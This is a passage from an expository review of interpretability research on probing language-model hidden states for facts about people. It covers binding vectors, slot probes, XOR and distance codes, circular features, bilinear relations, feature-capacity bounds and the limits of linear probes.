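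Real hidden states contain more than this. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes at the end of the sentence that were right about 98 percent of the time, whichever person came first, when tested on the same pair of people they were trained on. When they left one pair, such as the doctor and nurse, out of training and tested on it, accuracy there fell to 28 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They attribute this below-chance score to the probing set-up. At the token for the person in question, accuracy was 59 to 64 percent, but random 16-dimensional parts of the hidden state gave 58 to 71 percent. The probes had learned to separate roles for particular words, without finding a general direction for "the one who acts". A probe trained only on texts about Alice and Bob could fail on Carol and Dan in the same way.

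### Names, jobs and cells

Feng and colleagues' method of matching jobs to names builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), which proposed that models mark related tokens with matching vectors. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.":

h("Greg") = name vector for Greg + binding vector for person 1

h("nurse") = job vector for nurse + matching binding vector for person 1

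The tokens "Laura" and "physicist" have the binding vectors for person 2. To find the subspace that contains these vectors, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two people's binding vectors, then tested which small changes to the hidden states restored the model's correct answers. A 50-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional hidden states was enough to contain the binding vectors.

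On passages written from templates, the occupation probe found exactly the right jobs every time. The full method also assigned every country, job and food to the right person in 97 percent of passages when it used the 50-dimensional binding subspace, but in none when it used a random 50-dimensional subspace with the same probes. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the passages as stories, the occupation probe still found the right set of jobs in 88 percent of them, but the full method got every fact right in only 55 percent. In an example with three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

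*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, a short conference paper without peer review, describes the binding information as a grid. Each attribute has an address made of two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, in the order in which the text introduces them. If a text first gives Paul's current job and the job he dislikes, and then does the same for Bob, Bob's current job is in cell (2, 1). A linear map W estimates the address from the hidden state h at the word for the job:

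(person number, relation number) ≈ Wh

The researchers fitted such maps for five kinds of text, one of them about jobs, on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A few dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. A map fitted to one kind of text typically explained between 45 and 80 percent of the variation in the addresses for another, so the grid only partly carries over.

They also changed addresses to test whether the models' answers changed accordingly. In an example about a brush made in China and designed in France, changing the relation number from 1 to 2 should change the answer from China to France. Such changes lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected one.

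To find Bob's job through the grid, a method must identify Bob as person 2, find the token whose address is (2, 1), and read the occupation there. A linear probe on one fixed token can't do this. Order of mention may also not be enough for long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds, across nine models, that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for entities in the middle of a text, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms.

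### Eight characters in one text

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested how much information one hidden state contains about several people. The study used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences per character. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "ambitious", but the traits don't include occupation or age. The probes used Qwen3-32B's hidden states at the full stops, at layer 45 of 64, to predict the trait of every character described so far.

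Bogdan and Lindsey expected that the direction for "patient" might depend on whether the patient character is the current one or an earlier one. Their probe therefore has several linear classifiers, which they call slots, and learns how much weight α to give each slot for each character:

p = softmax(Σ αₖWₖh)

The probe recovered a character's trait almost perfectly at the full stops in that character's description, and it also did well there on the previous character's trait. Accuracy dropped for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait stayed readable far into the text. The probe weights for the current and previous characters had a correlation of only 0.11, so a probe trained to read one would read the other poorly.

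Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 30 percent with one slot, 47 percent with two and 56 percent with four, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. Each prompt gives 144 combinations of a full stop and a character, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. Reading the current character perfectly and guessing the rest would score 27 percent, and reading the previous one perfectly too would score 46 percent, which is close to the results for one and two slots. A researcher who used only one classifier could easily conclude that the hidden state contains almost nothing about earlier characters.

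The model doesn't use everything the probe can read. Bogdan and Lindsey took short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and copied hidden states from one version of a list into another. When they copied the hidden states at Alice's sentence from a version in which she was tall, the model became more likely to answer that someone in the list was tall. Copying the hidden states at Bob's sentence, which also contain Alice's trait, had almost no effect. The same kind of copying did affect answers to "Who came after Alice?", so the model uses information about the previous character for some questions but not others.

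Similar slots appeared in conversations between a user and an assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey found no special slot for the user. When users described themselves, their traits appeared in the same places as those of invented characters. If a user's message ends with a story about an 80-year-old grandmother, a probe for the user's age might therefore return the grandmother's. Training on messages like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's, which also mention someone whose traits differ from the user's, helps prevent this.

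## Encodings that a linear probe cannot read

Even with the right token, correct labels and unlimited training data, a linear probe fails if no flat boundary separates the hidden states of the different classes. This can happen even with only two coordinates.

### Exclusive or

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The label y is the exclusive or (XOR) of x₁ and x₂, meaning it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

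| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To get every row right, a linear probe needs a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive on the two middle rows and negative on the others:

w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0

b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These can't both hold, so no linear probe gets all four rows right. The best linear probes get three right. For example, a probe that outputs 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ > ½ is wrong only on the last row.

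Training doesn't find even this partial solution. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe for a yes-or-no label, adjusts its weights until the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero. That gradient is

mean of (p − y)x

where p is the probability the probe gives to y = 1. When all the weights are zero, p is ½ on every row and the four terms cancel. The loss is convex, which means that it has no false minima, so a point with zero gradient is the best the probe can do. Logistic regression therefore settles on a constant probability of ½ and scores 50 percent, although a line that scores 75 percent exists. AUC doesn't reveal the pattern either, because every weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these points.

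An MLP probe needs only two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A linear probe would also succeed if the model computed the product x₁x₂ and stored it as a third coordinate, since y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

### Distance from a centre

A small network built for a 2026 interpretability puzzle hides a feature from linear probes in another way. It takes a sentence's vector from an existing encoder and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the sentence mentions food. Linear probes on the 64 coordinates of its second hidden layer had AUCs of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For the eighth, whether the sentence mentions a country, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and an MLP had an AUC of 0.987.

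Sentences that mention a country lie near the centre of a plane inside the 64-dimensional space, and the others lie farther out. Let x be a sentence's position along one axis through the centre. Country sentences have x near zero, while the others have large positive or negative values. A linear probe fails here for the same reason that it can't pick out the middle of three age groups, but logistic regression would work if it received x² as an extra input.

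One solver of the puzzle found that this axis was close to the direction for food. The sign of x showed whether the sentence mentioned food, and x² predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. The two features were statistically independent in the data, but the network had encoded both along this axis.

Another solver checked that the network uses distance from the centre of the plane. Moving non-country sentences towards the centre made the network answer "country" 82 percent of the time, and moving country sentences outwards removed that answer 99 percent of the time. These edits changed the other seven answers only about 1 percent of the time.

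The encoding is real, but it probably didn't arise by itself. The second solver suspected adversarial training, which penalises a network whenever a linear probe can read the chosen feature. When the first solver trained a new network with such a penalty, the linear probe's AUC for country ended at 0.52 and the MLP's at 0.97. Ordinary language model training puts no comparable pressure on a model to hide a person's job from a linear probe.

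There is some evidence that distance codes can also develop without it. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who studied GRUs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one token at a time. These networks represented a token's position in concentric layers.

### Classes with equal averages

In both the XOR and the distance code, the two classes have the same average hidden state. For XOR, both averages are (½, ½), and for an ideal distance code both are at the centre. This is the general condition for logistic regression to learn nothing. If a share π of the examples has y = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two classes, then the gradient at zero weights is

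π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

With unlimited data, a linear probe's weights stay at zero only if the average representation is identical for every class. Any difference between the averages lets the probe lower its loss at least slightly, though a small difference may not raise accuracy above the majority baseline.

Identical averages are unlikely for occupation, because in GPT-J the average hidden state for nurses would have to match the average for professors in all 4,096 coordinates. A researcher can check this without training a probe by comparing the distance between the two averages with the distances obtained after shuffling the labels. If the real distance is clearly larger, the encoding has a linear component, and a chance-level probe score is more likely to come from too few examples or poor training.

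An MLP can read the XOR and distance codes if it has enough training examples. A code that neither a linear probe nor an MLP can read would have to be more complex, such as one that depends on whether the number of 1s among twenty coordinates is odd. No one seems to have reported a language model that stores occupation or age this way.

### Black and white discs in Othello

Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello, once seemed to encode the board nonlinearly, because MLP probes classified squares as black, white or empty far more accurately than linear probes did. When Li and colleagues edited hidden states until the MLP probe classified the disc on one square differently, the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly, which showed that the model uses the information the probes had found.

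The apparent limit disappeared when Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", because the two ways of labelling are related by an XOR. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

m·t = +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read m. A probe for "black" has to multiply m by t, which a weighted sum can't do but an MLP can. Separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns should also work, since t is constant within each set.

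Relabelling needs some restraint, because a researcher who tries enough labels will eventually find one that a linear probe can read. Lee and colleagues make a related complaint about the claim that some features are linear. Its defenders can always say that a feature that fails the test was not one of the features they meant. The labels "mine" and "yours" are easy to justify in Othello because the rules are the same for both players.

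Models might also use relative labels for people. In a dialogue, a model could represent whether a character is older than the other speaker without representing either one's age group directly. A probe for "over forty" would then do badly on conversations that mix young and old speakers. This is untested but easy to check.

### Language models that make XOR linear

Language models sometimes compute the extra coordinate that lets a linear probe read an XOR. An informal experiment on LLaMA-2-13B used statements about the locations of cities. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes at the final full stop could read which name began the statement and whether "not" was present. They could also read the XOR of the two almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, a linear probe for the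 XOR scored no higher than 75 percent, the best a line can do on the four-point example.

If this is common, an XOR code is a less likely reason for a chance-level linear probe. But it creates a different problem when the test data differ from the training data. Suppose a = +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and b = +1 for formal biographies and −1 for informal ones. The hidden state has one coordinate for a and another for r·a·b, where r is the relative size of the XOR coordinate. If every training text is formal, b is always +1 and both coordinates predict the job. A probe that weights each coordinate by its size gives

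training score = (1 + r²)a

On informal texts the XOR coordinate changes sign:

test score = (1 − r²)a

When r is 1, the test score is zero for everyone, and the probe does no better than chance. When r is ½, the score shrinks from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign. In the LLaMA experiment, the hidden states varied much less along the XOR direction than along the directions for the name and for "not". A probe for whether a statement was true transferred well from "Alice:" to "Bob:", but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

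### Circles and spirals

The best-known nonlinear features in language models are circular. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in the middle layers of GPT-2-small and Mistral-7B. No single direction can represent the whole cycle, because arranging the days along a straight line puts two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

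Whether a linear probe can read a circle depends on the label. Put day k at the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

A softmax probe can use the seven points as its rows of weights. When the input is day k, its score for day j is then cos(2π(k − j)/7), which is largest when j equals k, so the probe names every day correctly. But a regression that predicts the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, explains at most 66 percent of the variation. For the question "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?", the best line gets five of the seven days right, only one more than always answering "no".

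Age is not cyclical, although month of birth is. A linear probe would also lose little accuracy if the representation of age were curved, unless the curve closed on itself. If ages were evenly spread along half a circle, from youngest to oldest, a linear regression would still explain almost 99 percent of the variation in age.

Models can represent numbers in shapes more complicated than a straight line. Lee and colleagues list a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) in which GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-3-8B represented the numbers in two-digit additions as a spiral. If such a spiral rises along one direction, a linear probe can read its height, even though the turns are nonlinear. For dates, the evidence favours a linear encoding. In the same list, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that LLaMA-2 and Pythia models linearly represent the release dates of books, which are similar to a person's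 birth year.

### Relations that depend on what they connect

A relation may be nonlinear even when the attribute is easy to read. McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, address the imperfect generalisation of the linear maps studied by Hernandez and colleagues. They report that the maps generalised better for facts the model retrieved more accurately, and better between facts whose entities were more similar in meaning. They conclude that how a model combines an entity with a relation depends nonlinearly on the entity's meaning.

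For occupation, this suggests that a linear map calculated from musicians might work better for other musicians than for judges. That would lower the faithfulness of an LRE, but not necessarily the accuracy of a trained probe. The same dependence on similarity would also appear if the relation were only mildly curved, because a linear approximation to any smooth curve is most accurate near the points where it was calculated. The conference abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

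Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found a bilinear alternative to linear maps. They trained transformers with 206 million parameters from scratch on the family relations of 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out all facts about fathers and mothers, which the models had to infer from other facts, such as who was whose son. Many models failed. This is an example of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is the parent of B" can't infer "B is the child of A". With enough weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, some models inferred the missing facts almost perfectly.

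Kim and colleagues then tested three descriptions of a relation between a subject's hidden state s and an object's hidden state o. One was an LRE, and another added a constant vector to s. The third was a bilinear score:

score = sᵀMo

The matrix M is specific to the relation, and the score should be near 1 for true facts and near 0 for false ones. In a model that had overcome the reversal curse, the bilinear probe was more than 95 percent accurate at its best layer. The other two probes stayed close to or below one third, the accuracy of a probe that identifies the family but not which member the question is about.

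The matrices also behaved like the relations they represented. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father". However, Kim and colleagues calculated the LRE from derivatives but fitted the bilinear matrices to data, so a trained linear map might have done better than the LRE. They did not check whether large pretrained models contain the same structure.

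A bilinear structure would not hide occupation from a linear probe. For a fixed object such as "nurse", Mo is just a vector of weights:

sᵀMo = s·(Mo)

A classifier for 31 jobs can therefore use 31 such vectors as its rows and reproduce the bilinear scores exactly. A classifier for fathers or company chief executives has no rows for the many answers that never appeared in training, while M can still be applied to them. The bilinear account could therefore explain the failures on fathers and chief executives, but not a failure on occupation.

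### How many features a linear probe can read

A model might also have too many features to keep them all linearly readable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that the phrase "linear representation" often combines. Let zᵢ be the strength of feature i in a text, and let aᵢ be the direction in which the model writes it. Under linear representation, the hidden state is a weighted sum of these directions:

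h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Under linear accessibility, each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. The probe's output is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over all j other than i

The sum is interference from the other features. With more features than coordinates, the model can't remove this interference completely, but can keep it small if only k of the m features are active in any one text.

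The number of coordinates d then has to grow with k as follows:

| Method of reading the features | Coordinates needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Best nonlinear method | at most k log(m/k) |
| Linear probes | between (k²/log k)·log(m/k) and k² log m |

The nonlinear figure comes from earlier work on compressed sensing, and the linear bounds are new. The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so a linear code can store far more features than it has coordinates. Doubling the number of active features, however, roughly doubles the coordinates that a nonlinear method needs and almost quadruples the number that linear probes need.

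The k² arises because interference from active features can add up. If each contributes at most ε/k, then k of them contribute at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping all the overlaps below ε/k requires d to be proportional to k²/ε². With 4,096 dimensions, a million features and ε = ½, the construction that Garg and colleagues use guarantees correct readings only when at most four features are active.

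That guarantee covers every feature in every possible combination, whereas a probe's accuracy is an average over ordinary texts. Interference from random directions partly cancels, so its typical size is √(k/d). For features that are either 0 or 1, a probe with its threshold at ½ then has an accuracy of about

Φ(½ / √(k/d))

For d = 4,096, this is over 99 percent with 100 active features and 84 percent with 1,000. Crowding alone is therefore unlikely to reduce a probe's accuracy on occupation to chance, unless the model encodes occupation much more weakly than its other features.

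It is unclear whether an MLP probe could exploit the gap between the linear and nonlinear bounds. The nonlinear method searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed hidden state, which takes much more computation than a small MLP performs. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and a single increasing activation function to a linear probe gives no substantial advantage, but they leave the question open for two-layer networks.

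### Models with the same output probabilities

A second theoretical result concerns whether linearity depends on the particular training run. In *All or None*, Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if relational linearity holds in one model, it holds in every model that gives the same next-token probabilities for every text.

A simple case shows why. The model's probabilities for the next token y come from the last hidden state f(x) and a vector g(y) for each token:

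p(y | x) = softmax(f(x)·g(y))

Suppose one model has the hidden state f(x) and token vectors g(y), and a second has the hidden state Af(x) and token vectors (A⁻¹)ᵀg(y), where A is an invertible matrix. The two models have the same dot products and therefore the same probabilities. If a linear probe with weights w reads occupation from the first model, then a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same scores on the second. When models with the same probabilities can differ only in this way, a linear probe can read occupation from all of them or from none.

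The theorem does not predict that GPT-J and OLMo will give the same result for occupation, because their output probabilities differ. It also concerns the last hidden state, while most probes for stored facts read middle layers. A network could turn a linear code for occupation into an XOR at layer 20 and undo the change by layer 30 without changing its predictions. Lee and colleagues note that theory mostly explains linear structure at the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

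### Accurate probes without a linear representation

High accuracy also doesn't show how a model organises its representation. In the framework of Garg and colleagues, the direction that reads a feature can differ from the one that writes it. Suppose a model writes "nurse" as (1, 0) and "over forty" as (1, 1). The probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the two features perfectly, but neither points in the direction the model used to write its feature. Adding the nurse probe's vector to a hidden state would make the person look more like a nurse and less like someone over forty.

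In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) question more generally whether a linear probe's accuracy shows that a representation is linear. A wide enough network with random weights computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth target. In their simulation with two hidden factors, linear probes on a random network recovered both factors almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units.

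They propose predicting the hidden state from the factors, the reverse of an ordinary probe, and measuring the share of its variance that the factors explain. If a representation has 100 independent coordinates of equal variance and one of them is the person's age, a linear probe recovers age perfectly, but age explains only 1 percent of the representation's variance.

In the simulation, a random network with 1,024 units had a reverse score of about 0.2, while networks trained to output the factors scored 0.78 without weight decay and 0.99 with it. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on all three networks despite these differences. Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models on drawn scenes of people and animals. For DINOv3-B/16, linear probes explained 88 percent of the variation in the figures' positions, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variation in the model's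 representation. When the same network had random weights, the positions explained 2 percent of the variation in its representation.

They also changed the drawing style between training and testing the probes. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Training the model had therefore produced directions that partly carried over to another style, even though the positions made up a small part of the representation.

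The reverse test sets a very high standard for a language model. Occupation is one of thousands of attributes a text may involve, so it should explain only a small share of the hidden state even if the model stores it along a single direction and uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of variance give too little weight to such features. They tested only vision models, but their change of style is easy to copy in a language model by training an occupation probe on encyclopedia entries and testing it on dialogues about other people.

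Random features are less of a concern when a probe's only input is the name of a person outside its training set, because these features contain no information about that person beyond the spelling of the name.
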